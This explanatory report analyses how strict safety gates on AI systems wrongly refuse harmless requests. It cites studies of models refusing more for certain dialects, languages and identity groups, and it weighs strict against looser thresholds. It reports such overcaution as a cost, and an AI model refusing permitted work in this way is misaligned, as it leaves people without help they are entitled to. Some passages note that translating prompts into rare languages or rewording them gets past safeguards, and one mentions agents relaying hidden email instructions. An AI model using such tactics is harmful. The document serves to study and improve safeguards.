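| Standard English, no profile | 95 | 5 | 4.5% |
| Singlish, no profile | 16 | 2 | 0.8% |

The gap between the Black and White profiles comes entirely from soft refusals. If a review had counted only hard refusals, White users would have appeared to be refused most often. But many of the soft refusals were requests to see the full prompt, which is a fairly natural response to half a sentence. All the profiles came with the same fragments, so the profile did change how often Gemma gave soft refusals, but that doesn't show that a safety rule was responsible.

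Haq and Saldías's results don't fully support their conclusion that dialect works as a "jailbreak" that gets past the model's safeguards. Without a profile, Gemma refused prompts in African American English slightly more often than prompts in standard English, and the difference is small enough to be chance. Most of the fall in refusals came from removing the profile. Singlish produced fewer refusals, but the study used only one Singlish sentence, so its wording may explain the result.

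Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, found that identity affected refusal rates less than the choice of model or task. They asked 16 open-weight models how a person from one of 15 groups, such as a Muslim or a transgender woman, would judge a text. Refusals averaged 1.4% on logic questions and 14.7% when the task was to rate how offensive a text was. On the offensiveness task, Llama2-13B refused 87% of the time and the newer Llama3.2-3B refused 0.1%. Prompts about a Black person had the highest refusal rate, at 14.7%, but those about a White person came second at 12.3%, so these models may have been reacting to any mention of race. Newer models did not always refuse less often than their predecessors, and Google's Gemma 2 refused more than the first Gemma.

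These results conflict less than they seem to, because the models in the persona study were playing members of the group rather than answering them. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) has the same limitation. It had Llama-3.1-8B answer a survey about abortion as invented women, and the model refused for 60% of those aged 15 to 18 and 6.6% of those aged 19 to 24. These rates don't show how the model would treat a real 17-year-old with a question. The other models in that study never refused outright, so a finding about one model may not apply to another.

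### Languages and dialects

The language a gate blocks most depends on the model and is not always the least common one. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), Llama refused 25% of harmless prompts in Amharic and 11.3% in Czech, while Olmo, another open model, refused 6.5% in Amharic and 47.9% in Czech. Additional multilingual safety training reduced Llama's rate to zero in both languages. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports that an older Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi, while Grok 3 and GPT-4o had the lowest refusal rates across the South Asian languages tested.

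Counting only refusals may also miss differences between groups. In *TukaBench* (2026), models often refused about half of the harmless prompts overall, but English and the African languages differed more clearly in how often replies were off-target or incoherent. Such replies fail a user as much as a refusal does, so a subgroup review should record them too.

A gate that scores text separately can block some dialects far more often than others. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, had GPT-5.4 rewrite 2,400 harmless image requests in five English dialects. One open-source filter blocked 15.6% of the standard versions, 32.4% of those in African American English and 43.8% of those in Chicano English. It blocked Indian English about as often as the standard versions, and Jamaican English only about 8% of the time. The researchers also added random typos to the standard versions until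 these differed from the originals about as much as the dialect versions did. The typos didn't have the same effect, so the filter was reacting to features of the dialects and not just to unusual text. Retraining it on equal amounts of each dialect removed the extra blocking.

A gate can also have a low false-positive rate in a language because it doesn't recognise the words. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that builds such systems, tested five open filters on hateful and harmless statements in eleven languages. A keyword filter flagged 52.7% of the harmless statements in English, 4.3% in Arabic and none in Hindi written in Latin letters. It also missed every hateful statement in Arabic and Hindi that contained no slurs or explicit insults. Judged by wrongful blocks alone, the filter would have seemed to treat Hindi speakers best, when it didn't recognise their words.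 Each group's false-positive rate therefore needs to be reported with its missed-harm rate, although missed harm is much harder to measure, as it is in the full traffic.

### Refusals that depend on who a request is about

A gate can also block a request because of the people it mentions, whoever sends it. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models on large public prompt sets. On one prompt set, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall, 11.5% of those about Latino people and 16.3% of those about Jewish people. The related Llama-3-8B refused someone who wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish. That writer belonged to the group mentioned, which is probably common, since people often ask about their own communities.

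Al Hasan and Biswas also correct for differences in the share of each group's prompts that are harmful. Suppose a model refuses 10% of harmless prompts and 90% of harmful ones, whichever group they mention. If 60% of the prompts about one group are harmful and 40% of those about another, the model will refuse 58% and 42% of them, although it treats the groups identically. The correction recalculates each group's rate as if all groups had the same mix of prompts. It changed the results by at most about two points. The figures for Jewish and Latino people come only from harmless prompts, so they don't need this correction, but the prompts about each group still differed in content.

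Testers can compare refusal rates across groups by using the same set of sentences and changing only the group's name. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral template prompts in English and none in Swahili, so it was English speakers who lost help. It refused 17.8% of the English prompts about a "Black person". Google's Gemini refused none in either language.

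When a model refuses requests about one group, it can also harm users outside that group. *VISTA* (2026) reports how often six models declined to describe people in images. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of the time for Asian people and 49.1% for Middle Eastern people, and Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% for Asian people and 35.4% for Black people. The other four models refused at most 2.2% for any group. A blind user relying on Phi-3.5-Vision or Qwen2-VL would miss descriptions of other people because of how those people looked.

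A high refusal rate protects a group when the requests that mention it are harmful. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) inserted 41 groups into 800 requests for abusive text. Across the models they tested, refusals were most frequent when the target was Mexican, Jewish or transgender, and less frequent when it was American, French or male. These refusals were correct, so the study doesn't measure wrongful blocks, but it suggests a risk in correcting wrongful blocks carelessly. An operator that made its gate less sensitive to the word "Jewish" could answer more harmless questions but also help write more abuse.

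### Why equal block rates can mean unequal harm

Suppose a wrongful block stops second-language writers from finishing their task 45% of the time, because few other tools work well in their language, but stops everyone else only 11.25% of the time. The gate's 4,000 blocks of second-language requests then prevent 1,800 tasks from being finished, and its 16,000 blocks of other requests prevent another 1,800. The total matches the 3,600 lost tasks estimated earlier, but half of those tasks belong to people who send 5% of the requests.

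If the operator equalises the block rates at 2%, the second-language writers get 1,000 of the 20,000 wrongful blocks and lose 450 tasks, while everyone else together loses about 2,140. A harmless request from a second-language writer is still four times as likely to end in a lost task as one from anyone else. Alternatives can also differ between individuals, as they did for the participants in the mental health study.

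An operator therefore has to choose which measure to equalise across groups. Precision is a bad measure of fairness because it depends on the base rate of harmful requests. The invented gate's precision would rise from about 0.9% to 8.7% in a group where one request in 500 is harmful, even though it would block harmless people in that group just as often.

Equal false-positive rates are a better minimum standard, because harmless requests from every group are then equally likely to be blocked. But an operator can equalize the rates without helping anyone. The hypothetical operator could close the gap by raising everyone else's rate to 8%, which would add about 60,000 wrongful blocks a month. The operator should therefore publish the worst-treated group's rate as well as the gap.

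The measure closest to harm is the expected loss per harmless request:

expected loss = false-positive rate × average loss from a wrongful block

In the example, equalising this would mean blocking 0.5% of second-language requests for every 2% of the others. If the operator did this by using a looser threshold for second-language writers, attackers could pretend to be in that group. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which translating harmful prompts into less common languages raised the share that got past a model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. It would be safer to improve the classifier in those languages and reduce the harm from each remaining block, for example with a fallback model that works well in the person's language or a quick human review.

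To calculate the expected loss, the operator has to measure each group's outcomes as well as how often it is blocked. If second-language writers made up 20% of the people in the low-risk trial described earlier, about 200 of them would be among the 1,000 people allowed and about 200 among the 1,000 blocked. That would be enough to estimate a 45-point loss to within about nine points. For a much smaller group, the operator would have to deliberately recruit more members.

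## Choosing a threshold from the costs of both errors

An operator that knows how often its gate wrongly blocks people, and how much harm that does, still has to decide how strict to make the gate. The best setting depends on how bad it is to block a harmless request and how bad it is to allow a harmful one.

### The cost rule

Suppose a request has a probability p of leading to harm. Let C_FP be the cost of a wrongful block and C_FN the cost of a missed harm. Then:

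expected cost of blocking = (1 − p) × C_FP

expected cost of passing = p × C_FN

The gate should block when blocking has the lower expected cost, that is, when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN. Solving for p gives:

block when p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

To minimize expected cost, a gate should block a request when its probability of being harmful exceeds the cost of a wrongful block divided by the combined cost of a wrongful block and a missed harm. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states this rule, and *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) derives it in full. If both errors are equally bad, the gate should block anything more than 50% likely to be harmful. If a wrongful block costs $6 and a missed harm costs $1,000, the cut-off is 6 / 1,006, or about 0.6%, so the gate should block even a request that is 99% likely to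 be harmless. Banks do something similar when they refuse a very large card payment that is probably legitimate.

Each cost is the difference between the outcome of blocking a request and the outcome of passing it. Elkan warns that people often measure these costs from inconsistent baselines. His example is a cost table published with a well-known set of German loan data. The table assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer, 5 to lending to a bad one and 0 to the two correct decisions. But refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whoever applied, so both refusals should have the same entry. This error gives the wrong total cost but the right threshold, because the differences are still 1 and 5. An operator can get the threshold wrong too, by counting the full value of the answer as lost in a wrongful block when the person got most of it from a fallback model, or by counting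 the full damage from a missed harm when the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere.

The rule also needs real probabilities, and a classifier's scores often aren't. Suppose an operator trains a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and it gives a new request a 90% chance of being harmful. In the invented assistant's traffic only one request in 5,000 is harmful. Elkan proved a formula for correcting a probability when the base rate changes, which is simplest in terms of odds:

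corrected odds = odds from the score × (odds of harm in real traffic / odds of harm in the training data)

The score gives odds of 9 to 1 that the request is harmful. The ratio of harmful to harmless requests is 1 to 1 in the training data but 1 to 4,999 in real traffic, so the corrected odds are 9 to 4,999, a probability of about 0.18%. With costs of $6 and $1,000, the gate should let this request through. The correction assumes that real traffic differs from the training data only in the base rate of harmful requests, so harmful and harmless requests each look the same in both.

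An operator whose classifier gives unreliable probabilities can still use the rule if the classifier ranks requests in roughly the right order. Ling and Sheng describe trying many thresholds on labelled examples and keeping the one whose errors do the least total harm.

### The cost of the last few stops

Suppose researchers estimated in follow-up studies that a wrongful block on the invented assistant costs an average of $6, including lost tasks and delays. The operator is considering a looser setting that would block 0.5% of harmless requests instead of 2%, and 180 of the 200 harmful requests instead of 190.

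| Setting | Wrongful blocks a month | Their cost | Harmful requests stopped | Average cost per stop | Cost of each extra stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | $0 | 0 | – | – |
| Looser gate | about 5,000 | $30,000 | 180 | $167 | $167 |
| Strict gate | about 20,000 | $120,000 | 190 | $632 | $9,000 |

Moving from the looser gate to the strict one costs another $90,000 and stops ten more harmful requests, or $9,000 for each extra one. The average of $632 per stop is much lower because it includes the 180 stops that the looser gate would have made anyway.

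Suppose a missed harm costs $2,000 on average. The strict gate then prevents $380,000 of harm a month for $120,000, a gain of $260,000 over having no gate. The looser gate prevents $360,000 of harm for $30,000, a gain of $330,000, so it is better by $70,000 a month. Comparing $2,000 with $632, the strict gate's average cost per harm prevented, would show only that the strict gate is better than no gate. The strict gate becomes the better choice only if a missed harm costs more than $9,000.

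The strict gate blocks about 15,000 requests that the looser one would pass, and ten of them, or about one in 1,500, are harmful. If each wrongful block costs $6, blocking these requests is worthwhile only if a missed harm costs at least $9,000.

The requests nearest the looser threshold are probably the most dangerous of the 15,000, so the first few extra stops may cost much less than $9,000 each and the last few much more. An operator should therefore compare several thresholds between the looser and stricter ones to find the best setting. The estimates will be rough because they depend on very few harmful requests. Even if reviewers read all 15,000 and found ten harmful ones, the long-run monthly average could plausibly be from about 5 to 18. Each extra stop would then cost between about $5,000 and $19,000.

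A fallback can change the decision even if the classifier stays the same. If blocked users get a decent answer from a weaker model and lose only $1 on average, the ten extra stops cost $15,000 in total, or $1,500 each. The strict gate is then better if a missed harm costs more than $1,500. However, the weaker model may also give the harmful user some help. If it prevents only 80% of the harm that a refusal would, the strict gate is better only if a missed harm costs more than $1,875.

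Urgent requests, by contrast, raise the cost of each extra stop. Suppose the $6 average came from studies that included no emergencies, and one wrongful block in 1,000 affects someone like the pharmacist with the poisoned child, at a cost of $20,000. The strict gate's 15,000 additional wrongful blocks would include 15 such cases, which would add $300,000 to the total and raise the cost of each extra stop from $9,000 to $39,000.

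Elkan points out that costs can differ from case to case, as with card payments, where the loss from approving a fraud grows with the amount. A gate could, in principle, also use a different cut-off for each request. If a missed harm costs $9,000, the gate should block an ordinary request with more than a 0.07% chance of harm, but answer the pharmacist with a poisoned child in the room unless the chance is above 69%. But an attacker can make the same claim, so the operator would need evidence that is hard to fake, such as an account a hospital has verified in advance.

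### Comparing thresholds when people dispute the costs

People who disagree about whether a missed harm costs $1,000 or $1 million may still agree on which gate is better. A method from medicine, described in *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006), helps to check this. It starts from the idea that the risk at which a patient would choose treatment shows how they weigh a missed disease against unnecessary treatment. A man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20%, but not if it were lower, is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The odds at his threshold, 20 to 80, are the ratio of the harm of an unnecessary biopsy to the harm of a missed cancer.

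The method subtracts false positives from true positives after converting them at that ratio. For a gate:

net benefit = harmful requests stopped − wrongful blocks × (C_FP / C_FN)

A net benefit of 130 means the gate does as much good as one that stopped 130 harmful requests and blocked no harmless ones. The medical version divides the net benefit by the number of patients, which doesn't affect the ranking. The analyst repeats the calculation for a range of cost ratios and includes the two simplest policies, treating everyone and treating no one. For the invented assistant, these correspond to blocking every request and having no gate.

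| One missed harm is as bad as | No gate | Looser gate | Strict gate | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 wrongful blocks | 0 | −320 | −1,810 | −99,780 |
| 100 wrongful blocks | 0 | 130 | −10 | −9,798 |
| 1,000 wrongful blocks | 0 | 175 | 170 | −800 |
| 10,000 wrongful blocks | 0 | 179.5 | 188 | 100 |
| 100,000 wrongful blocks | 0 | 180 | 189.8 | 190 |

The looser gate is best when a missed harm is between about 28 and 1,500 times as bad as a wrongful block, and the strict gate is best above that range. Two people who put the ratio at 50 and 1,000 would therefore both choose the looser gate. Disagreement about the ratio affects the choice between these two gates only when the estimates fall on opposite sides of 1,500.

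*Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) applies this to data from 740 men who had a biopsy, 192 of whom had cancer. Using a statistical model to choose whom to biopsy was better than biopsying everyone at any threshold above about 10%, and better than biopsying no one up to about 90%. The researchers thought most men's thresholds would fall between 10% and 40%, so the model was the best choice for nearly everyone. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) recommends a test only if it has the highest net benefit across the whole range of reasonable preferences.

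People disagree much more about how much worse one error is than the other for AI gates than they do in medicine. A doctor and a patient may differ by a factor of six or so, but people who worry about engineered pandemics and people who don't may differ by a factor of a million. Net benefit also counts every stop equally. If one of the ten extra stops concerns a pathogen and nine concern pranks, the operator should calculate net benefit separately for each kind of harm.

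### The case for a strict gate

Some harms that AI gates try to prevent are far larger than any in the example so far. If a harmful request has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 billion of damage, stopping it is worth $10,000 on average, even though a catastrophe is very unlikely. The invented assistant's strict gate would then be worth using, because its last ten stops cost $9,000 each. The damage may also be irreversible. A user who got no answer can usually ask again, but nobody can recall a pathogen once it has started to spread, and money can't compensate people who have died.

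Attackers also adapt to the gate. The estimate of ten extra stops is based on people who used the assistant while the strict gate was in place. After the operator loosens it, some of them will find out what now gets through and tell others. If the strict gate would then stop 30 more harmful requests than the looser one, instead of ten, each extra stop costs only $3,000. Attackers can also reword a blocked request and try again. The strict gate misses 5% of harmful requests and the looser one 10%. If each rewording had an independent chance of success, someone who tried ten versions would have a 40% chance of getting at least one through the strict gate and a 65% chance with the looser one.

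Most victims of a catastrophe would be people who had never used the assistant. They have no say in its threshold, whereas paying customers can complain about refusals or leave. An operator that weighs only its own gains and losses will probably set the gate too loose for the most dangerous topics.

Finally, an operator can start with a strict threshold and loosen it later. Keeping the strict setting for three months costs the invented assistant's users $270,000 more than the looser one would, but it gives the operator time to study misuse and improve the classifier before taking a risk it can't undo. Anthropic took this approach with Fable 5's biology safeguards.

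### How far the case holds

The weakest part of this argument is the one-in-a-million figure, because nobody has measured it. By the rule for zero counts, ruling out a chance of one in a million takes about three million harmful requests that got through without a catastrophe. Even if all 200 of the invented assistant's monthly harmful requests got through, that would take 1,250 years. Yet the decision is very sensitive to this figure. If the chance is one in ten million, stopping a harmful request is worth $1,000 and the looser gate is clearly better, but if it is one in 100,000, stopping one is worth $100,000 and the strict gate is clearly better.

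*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 specialists in late 2024 to rate their agreement with statements on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, they agreed that a lack of reliable methods for estimating risk makes it hard to set limits on acceptable risk (1.23), mildly supported basing those limits on cost-benefit analysis (0.59), and were neutral on whether exceeding a limit should automatically decide what happens to a system (0.00). The survey was about whole AI systems, so it is only indirect evidence about single requests.

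This uncertainty doesn't by itself favour looser gates. The same experts agreed even more strongly that companies may play down risks to stay within a limit (1.44). They also supported the principle, used in other dangerous industries, that a company facing a moderate risk should add protections unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit (0.90). An operator following this principle would accept a cost per stop somewhat above its best estimate of the harm, but would still have to specify how far above.

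Very large estimates of harm can justify closing an assistant altogether, which few defenders of strict gates want. If each harmful request carried a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion pandemic, stopping one would be worth $1 million. Closing the invented assistant would stop the last ten harmful requests at about $588,000 each, assuming that every lost answer still cost $6, so closing it would be better than running either gate. Anyone who accepts that estimate but wants the assistant to stay open needs some other reason to think that a stop is worth less.

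One such reason is that the harmful user may have other tools. If 70% of the people the gate stops then get equally good help elsewhere, a stop that seemed to be worth $10,000 is worth $3,000, and the strict gate now costs more than it saves. The saponin refusal probably prevented almost no harm for this reason. This argument is much weaker for a model that can do things no other available model can. It gets stronger as competitors catch up, so an operator should recalculate its threshold from time to time even if its own model hasn't changed.

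A strict gate meant to be temporary can also last much longer than planned. The invented assistant's strict gate costs $90,000 a month more than the looser one, or more than $1 million a year, and almost none of that falls on the operator. An operator that waits for proof that loosening the gate is safe may never loosen it, because nobody can prove the absence of a one-in-a-million risk. The operator would do better to decide at the start what evidence would justify loosening, and to have the strict setting expire on a fixed date unless someone makes a new case for it.

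These replies count most against a strict gate that covers everything. Suppose two of the ten extra stops concern pathogens and cause 1,000 of the 15,000 extra wrongful blocks. Those two stops cost $3,000 each, which is cheap if they reduce the chance of an epidemic. The other eight cost $10,500 each and may prevent only petty fraud. The operator should then keep the strict threshold for pathogens and loosen it for everything else.

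The threshold for approving a drug can be varied in the same way. A regulator usually accepts a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work, whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, used data on how much death and disability each disease causes to estimate the cost of approving a useless drug and the cost of rejecting a good one. They then calculated the rate of approving useless drugs that would minimise the expected total cost. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, the best rate was about 24% to 28%. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, it was 1.2% to 1.5%, so the usual 2.5% was slightly too lenient.

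In drug trials, as with AI gates, a mistaken rejection most hurts people with no good alternative. But a useless cancer drug mainly harms the patients who take it, and nobody is trying to get it approved by deception. The study therefore supports varying the threshold with the stakes, but it gives no reason to accept a 25% error rate for questions about pathogens.

### Why the chosen rate may not hold in use

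These calculations assume that a gate set to block 0.5% of harmless requests will actually block 0.5%. If it blocks 2% instead, the looser gate does as much harm by blocking harmless requests as the strict one does, and it stops fewer harmful requests.

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) found an error of this size in classifiers that detect fraudulent emails and spam. They used labelled emails to choose a threshold at which Claude Sonnet 4 should have flagged 1% of legitimate messages. On other emails from the same collection, it flagged 4%. The model gave only 11 different scores, so large groups of emails had the same score and no threshold could separate them.

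The researchers then set the threshold with a method called conformal calibration. The operator collects n requests that it knows are harmless, scores them all and sets them aside. For each new request it calculates:

(1 + number of the n harmless requests that scored at least as high) / (n + 1)

With 1,000 harmless examples and a target rate of 1% for wrongful blocks, the gate blocks a request only if at most nine of the examples scored at least as high. This lowered Claude's rate of false alarms to 0.8%, but the share of bad emails it caught also fell, from 94% to 88%. The method makes the rate of wrongful blocks more predictable, but it doesn't make the classifier better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

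With a small set of examples, the false-positive rate depends heavily on which examples are drawn. Bista and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of different sizes for BERT, an older language model they had trained for the task. The false-positive rate averaged 0.6% at every size, but with 100 examples it typically varied by about 0.6 percentage points between draws, so some draws exceeded the 1% target. With 1,000 examples it varied by about 0.2 points. They recommend using at least 1,000 examples and having people review every case until the operator has that many.

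The invented assistant's looser gate has a target of 0.5%, so it needs at least 199 harmless examples before the formula allows it to block anything. With exactly 199, it would block only requests that scored higher than all of them. The gate would still have about a 14% chance (0.99¹⁹⁹) of a true wrongful-block rate above 1%, which would at least double the harm from those blocks.

Even a large set of examples helps only if future harmless requests resemble it. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on emails from one source and tested it on another, the model flagged 2.1% of legitimate messages instead of the intended 1%. Some other combinations of model and source met the target. The guarantee covers only the average over all harmless requests, so a gate can meet its target and still block second-language writers several times as often as everyone else.

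*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, November 2026) found a much larger failure when testing a classifier meant to detect AI agents passing on malicious instructions hidden in emails. The classifier raises an alert when an agent's reply copies too much text from earlier messages. Xiao took 192 harmless replies from each of two OpenAI models and set a threshold for each model that would allow at most three alerts. None of the replies triggered one. Xiao then tested 192 new harmless replies from each model, written for different requests and based on differently formatted emails. The classifier flagged 15 from GPT-6 Luna (7.8%) and 69 from GPT-6.1 Sol (35.9%).

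Chance could explain part of Luna's result. The 192 replies used for calibration came from only 24 request templates, so zero alerts was weaker evidence than the number of replies suggests. Chance is a much less likely explanation for Sol's 69 alerts. The recalibrated classifier raised no alerts in an earlier test where the new replies shared their request templates with the calibration set, which also suggests that the change of task caused the alerts. The percentages show that an operator can see no false alarms during calibration and then wrongly flag more than a third of a new kind of harmless work. They don't predict how often the classifier would flag real office email, because half of the tasks asked the agent to quote or reuse text, which the classifier treats as suspicious.

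An operator can reduce this risk by drawing its harmless examples from recent traffic and including every kind of work it expects. It also has to recalibrate whenever it changes the classifier, because the old scores no longer apply. Between recalibrations, it can review a random sample of blocked requests to see whether wrongful blocks have started to rise.

### When several gates act together

Most operators use more than one gate, and testing each separately can badly underestimate how many harmless requests they block together. If the invented assistant had three gates that each blocked 0.5% of harmless requests, and all three blocked the same ones, the total would be 0.5%, at a cost of $30,000 a month. If their errors were independent, the total would be about 1.5%, at a cost of about $90,000 a month.

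Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that the true total can be higher still. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and sent it 100 harmless prompts. The bare model refused 8% of them, and with one safeguard at a time the system refused between 8% and 39%. Sixty percent of the prompts were refused by at least one of the single-safeguard versions, so an operator relying on the separate tests would predict a 60% refusal rate for the full stack. With all seven safeguards in place, the system refused 83%, including 23 prompts that none of the single-safeguard versions had refused.

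The extra refusals probably arose because some safeguards change the model's input. One adds instructions that encourage the model to refuse. Another makes several slightly garbled copies of the prompt and goes with the majority of the replies. The model may answer a prompt under either change alone but refuse it under both. For 400 of OR-Bench's alarming-sounding prompts, the expected number of refusals based on separate tests was 360, but the stack refused 398.

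The same study also shows that a threshold calibrated on one set of prompts can block a much larger share of another. The researchers set one safeguard, which reads the model's internal activity, to block about 1% of a collection of general instructions, but it blocked 26% of the 100 harmless prompts in their main test and 15% of the OR-Bench prompts.

These rates are far higher than would be acceptable in a commercial assistant. The model is old, some of the safeguards are crude, and both test sets contain harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, so the gap between prediction and result may be a different size in current products. But any system in which one layer alters what another layer reads could have the same problem, and an operator can easily check for it by sending a sample of harmless requests through the whole stack.

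The operator should also calculate the marginal cost of each layer by running the stack with and without it. If adding a third layer to the invented assistant caused 4,000 more wrongful blocks and stopped one more harmful request, stopping that request would cost $24,000, even if the layer had looked cheap when tested alone.

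## Why passing contract tests does not show that a gate helps

After choosing a threshold, an operator has to check that the gate's software applies it. Programmers do this with contract tests, which automatically check that a software component returns the response its specification requires for a given input. A gate can pass all of these tests and still do more harm than good.

Contract tests were developed for programs that depend on each other. *Pact Testing*, a guide for UK government developers, gives the example of a program that reads a particular field in another program's replies. Without a contract test, the developers of the second program might remove the field and not know that they had broken the first. The *Introduction* to Pact, a tool for writing these tests, compares them to testing a smoke alarm by pressing its button instead of setting the house on fire. Pressing the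 button shows that the alarm can sound, but not that it would detect smoke or that anyone would get out in time.

Developers who build on someone else's assistant can use contract tests too. *Contract Test* (2011) recommends running them as often as the outside service tends to change, and says once a day is plenty in many cases. With a daily test of the format of refusals, a developer would notice if the operator changed, for example, the label on them.

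### Four tests that both settings pass

Suppose the invented assistant's classifier scores each request from 0 to 1. The strict gate acts at 0.2 and the looser one at 0.6. Both gates have the same specification, which lists four requirements. To test these requirements, a programmer replaces the classifier with a stand-in that returns whatever score the test needs.

| Promise | Strict gate (0.2) | Looser gate (0.6) |
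|---|---|---|
| Block a request that scores at or above the threshold | Blocks a score of 0.20 | Blocks a score of 0.60 |
| Pass a request that scores below the threshold | Passes a score of 0.19 | Passes a score of 0.59 |
| Hold a request that has no score | Holds it | Holds it |
| Log every decision | Logs all three | Logs all three |

Both gates pass all four tests, but the strict gate blocks every request that scores between 0.2 and 0.6, while the looser one allows them all. About 15,000 harmless requests and ten harmful ones fall in that range each month. The tests can't show which gate is better because they don't evaluate the choice of threshold.

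A programmer could add a test that a score of 0.4 leads to a block. The looser gate would fail it, but only because someone had written the strict threshold into the specification. Pact's *Contract Tests vs Functional Tests* warns against such tests. In its example, a service limits usernames to 20 characters, and a test checks that it rejects one with 21. If the service later allows 50 characters, the test fails, although no program that uses the service is worse off. Pact recommends testing how the service reports a bad name and leaving the exact rules to the service's own tests. By that standard, the logging test isn't purely a contract test either, because it checks something other than the gate's reply.

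A far worse gate would also pass the contract tests. They never run the real classifier, so it could score requests by length, or give the most dangerous requests the lowest scores, and every test would still pass.

### What the tests do establish

An operator still needs these tests, because anyone measuring a gate assumes that it follows its settings. Suppose the strict gate's classifier fails to return a score for 10% of requests, and a fault lets those requests through. The gate then stops about 171 harmful requests a month instead of 190, and blocks about 18,000 harmless ones instead of 20,000. The test with a missing score would catch this fault. Without that test, an analyst might blame the classifier and lower the threshold, which would block more harmless requests and leave the fault in place.

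Faulty logs can distort an estimate in the same way. Suppose the software fails to log one block in five. An operator that reviews a random sample of the log and scales up the result will estimate about 16,000 wrongful blocks when there were actually 20,000.

Even the difference between "above" and "at or above" can matter. Some classifiers give many inputs the same score, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in Bista and colleagues' tests. If 3,000 harmless requests score exactly 0.2 and a programmer writes "above" by mistake, the strict gate stops blocking all of them, along with any harmful requests at that score.

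If 1% of requests have no score, 10,000 people a month wait for someone to review their held requests. The gate passes the test however long the review takes, even if it never happens.

### Verification, validation and a ladder of evidence

Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks that it serves its purpose. *Validation vs. Verification*, written by the US Federal Highway Administration for people who build traffic systems, phrases them as questions: "Did we build the system correctly?" and "Did we build the right system?" Teaching slides from UC Irvine trace a similar pair of questions to a 1984 paper by the software engineer Barry Boehm.

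Of the two kinds of wrongful block, verification against the gate's written policy can find only classifier false positives. Finding policy false positives requires validation, which NASA's software handbook describes as making sure that engineers have specified the right behaviour.

Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) define validation of a product as checking that it meets customers' needs when typical operators use it in a typical setting. For a safety gate, the customer isn't obvious. A gate that protects its operator from bad press may satisfy the operator completely and still fail a pharmacist who is trying to help a poisoned child.

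The evidence about a gate can be arranged as a ladder, from whether the software works to whether people are better off.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contract tests | The software applies its settings and records its decisions | Whether the scores have anything to do with harm |
| Accuracy on labelled cases | The gate can tell these harmful requests from these harmless ones | Whether the labels are right and whether real requests are similar |
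| Accuracy in live traffic | How many harmless requests the gate blocks in use, and very roughly how many harmful ones it misses | What people do after a block |
| Changed decisions | The gate changes what people do, such as giving up or using another model | Whether anyone is better or worse off as a result |
| Changed outcomes | The gate made people better or worse off on average in the setting studied | Why it did, and whether it would do the same elsewhere or a year later |

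Anthropic's 85% cut in Fable 5's biology fallbacks shows a change in live traffic but doesn't measure accuracy. Kireyev's estimates of how many people kept talking to a model after a refusal are evidence about people's decisions. Neither can replace evidence about outcomes. Outcomes alone aren't enough either. If a trial finds no effect, the gate may never have acted, or it may have acted and made no difference. Telling these apart also requires lower-level evidence, such as data on live traffic and decisions.

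A gate may not improve outcomes even if it is accurate and changes people's decisions. Hospitals have tested this with automated safety alerts.

### A hard stop on a dangerous pair of drugs

Warfarin prevents blood clots. Patients who take it together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Hospital software usually warns clinicians who order both, but it gives so many warnings that clinicians learn to ignore them. In a study published in 2010, Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues tested a stronger intervention at two Philadelphia hospitals.

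They used what Penn Medicine calls a "nearly hard stop". A soft stop only warns the clinician, and a hard stop blocks the order. A nearly hard stop blocks it unless the clinician confirms, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needs both drugs. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, clinicians could get past it by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular type of pneumonia or by phoning the pharmacist.

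The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, mostly resident physicians, to the new stop or to the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist contacted anyone who ordered both drugs. They counted a response as "desired" if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) with the stop and 20 of 148 (13.5%) without it, so the stop changed prescribing as intended.

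The trial nevertheless ended a few weeks early, after about six months, because the stop had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, and International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that delays lasted up to three days. Penn Medicine says that none of the four was harmed, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the stop "actually hurt people". Strom may have been counting the delay itself as a harm.

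The trial's main measure could not have revealed the delays, because it counted a clinician giving up on a drug as a desired response even when the patient urgently needed the drug. Monitoring requested by the university's ethics board revealed them. The board had at first objected to the trial because it thought the stop would so obviously help that withholding it from the comparison group would be unethical.

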